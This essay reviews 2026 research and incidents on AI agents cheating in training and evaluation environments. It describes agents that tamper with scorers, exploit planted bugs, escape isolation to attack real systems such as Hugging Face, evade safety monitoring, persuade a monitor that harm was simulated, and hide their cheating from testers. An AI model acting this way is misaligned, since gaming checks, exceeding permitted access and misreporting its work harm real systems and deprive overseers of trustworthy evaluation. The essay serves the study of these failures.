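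In the matching argument, the designers' intentions don't guide an optimiser because the score doesn't measure them. But a language model can understand those intentions, so it could in principle respect them where the environment doesn't enforce them. METR points out that models get no reward for their scores in its tests. The cheating is therefore probably a habit from training, where it was rewarded.

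### Training on exploitable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of its models' misbehaviour to faulty training environments. Some of these let a model cheat, and others can't be solved without cheating.

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add more and more disclaimers because a reward for honesty favoured them. By spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the automatic checks flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Reviewers had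 dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

The environments fell behind partly because there were too many for the available reviewers to check. This differs from the problem in the matching argument, because even a reviewer much smarter than the model would have run out of time.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, to see what effect such environments can have. It then put the model into simulated scenarios in which another language model made up the result of every action. The trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training did not go as far, nor did the public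 Claude models that Anthropic tested.

This is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. But the statement includes no rates, and Anthropic chose all 80 environments because they were exploitable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of exploitable environments does in ordinary training.

An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, also found that learning to cheat in real training environments led to wider misbehaviour. The researchers reduced this misbehaviour by telling the model that cheating was allowed. This may have helped because a model isn't practising disobedience when it takes a shortcut its trainers have permitted.

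### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the OpenAI case, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring software worked. They wrongly believed that it would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so they put a lot of effort into defeating that check.

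Some agents also risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. As with Ofria's digital organisms, a designer who considered only whether the test could withstand one agent would have underestimated what it had to withstand.

Anthropic has reported four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which dated from January. It later searched 481 million and found no others as serious. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's systems would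 otherwise have caught the incidents.

Anthropic at first said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in a fuller assessment, and now blames recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the configuration error. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model decided it was using a complete replica of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs it continued the attack.

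Yudkowsky and Soares expected a capable AI to recognise the real world, but at least one of these models explained away the evidence that its environment was real. They had criticised a plan that relied on an AI behaving well because it might still be in a simulation, whereas Mythos 5 used that possibility as an excuse for behaving badly.

At AISI the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, in 10 of which agents took actions outside the test that nobody had authorised. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no resulting harm, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. It gives several causes:

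- The agents pursued their goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to think that it had no permitted solution.
- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.
- The instructions did not rule out the behaviour.

Some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

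These incidents support the matching argument to different degrees. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, which is the kind of failure the argument predicts. The models in the Anthropic and AISI cases had no barrier to get past. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also argues that a model should behave well when such safeguards fail.

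### Asking the agent to leave the fault alone

If an agent declined to exploit its environment, the environment could be much less capable than the agent. The simplest way to try to get this behavior is to instruct the agent not to exploit the environment.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts checked. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions added a few sentences that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under these instructions, and a warning increased cheating in four models. The models also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own software, much as attackers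 look for the remaining weaknesses in a verifier after it has been repaired.

Training could change an agent's disposition more reliably. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and the testers repeat each version five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

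| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. A few runs could account for the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the gap between 1% and 50%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences in the environment can't explain the larger gap. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

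Raw capability doesn't seem to explain such differences either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models showed no clear trend. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates, based on 475 runs per model, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI concludes that how developers train a model substantially affects how much it cheats.

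### Exploits planted on purpose

Most of these studies rely on people or language models to notice cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting exploits in 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship. They gave the agent access to a small set of files. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution, or the game's code contained a deliberate bug. In the two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's private instructions or add text to what the opponent saw. The program recorded every use of a planted exploit, so no judge had to decide whether the agent had used one.

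The table shows six of the twelve models. The first three columns give the share of trials in which the model used an exploit. Each trial is a series of three games.

| Model | Hidden solution | Planted bug | Average of all four exploits | Games won when not cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
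| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 28.5% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Codex were about equally good at the games, but Codex cheated almost three times as often. Across all twelve models, the correlation between honest win rate and cheating is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest player. At least in these games, a model's skill is a poor predictor of whether it will cheat.

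A model that avoids one way of cheating may use another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but used the planted bug in 28% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug far less than the other models but read or edited its opponent's instructions in about a third of trials. An average across these behaviors can hide a weakness that matters greatly in a particular environment.

Roth and colleagues also found that most models cheated more as the games got harder, which fits AISI's account of its incident. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. In Roth and colleagues' tests, forbidding cheating reduced it in every model but didn't end it. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure.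 In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once nearly always did so again.

The method can establish with certainty only what an agent did, not why, since an agent might open a file out of curiosity. The ordinary instructions required the models to follow the rules of the game but did not forbid reading other files, so some of what Roth and colleagues count as cheating is debatable. The program also can't detect an exploit that nobody planted.

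### What a low rate of cheating can mean

A rate like GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that the model is honest, that it recognised the tests, or that the testers missed most of its cheating.

Some cheating may go undetected. METR compared two ways of finding it, checking unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. The first found three cases and the second found four, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate from this overlap is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6 cases in total, which would mean both methods missed one. If both overlook the same subtle tricks, they would have missed more. These numbers are tiny, but METR itself thinks it may have found far too few cases.

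The models are not much help in finding the rest. In AISI's tests, when asked about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When Anthropic tried a new monitor for sabotage and reckless behaviour on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and so no harm was being done. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

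Planted exploits solve the problem of missed cheating, at least for those exploits, but they don't stop a model from recognising a test. A file of answers left in an easy place may even look like a trap. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, but a model can recognise a test it has never seen. This may partly explain the low cheating rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when peralice told it that it was being tested.

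Recognizing a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better, though. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Their 30% might overstate how often they would harm real people, or they might also be using the idea of a simulation as an excuse.

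Testers learn more about a model's disposition by changing the evidence it sees and watching whether its behaviour changes than by measuring a single rate of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have given weight to permission but misjudged whether it had it, while Mythos 5 seems to have given permission less weight. Developers would want to correct these faults differently, but a count of attacks would not distinguish them.

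The large differences between models on Gray Swan's test are hard to explain unless the models really behave differently. I think training has probably made some models more honest, but the lowest rates are weak evidence of how honest those models are outside tests.

### Why a good disposition still needs a sound environment

Anthropic found that adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, and it thinks this may be why its newest models do better. It could not find a single cause of biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training environments were not directly rewarding it.

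A good disposition also has to last. In a separate study of methods for correcting misbehaviour, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The improvements might fade, because even an agent that rarely cheats can earn most of its rewards by cheating if the task is hard enough.

Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts and that cheating always works. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of its rewards that come from cheating is

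0.008 / (0.008 + 0.992p)

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Share of rewards earned by cheating |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0 | 100% |

Training mostly reinforces honest work on easy tasks, but when a task can't be solved honestly, it reinforces only cheating, even if the agent rarely tries it. The agent would then cheat more often and earn more reward, which would reinforce the cheating further.

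Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm, before running each challenge, that it can be solved. One honest solution is enough to show this, and the checker doesn't have to predict how an agent might cheat.
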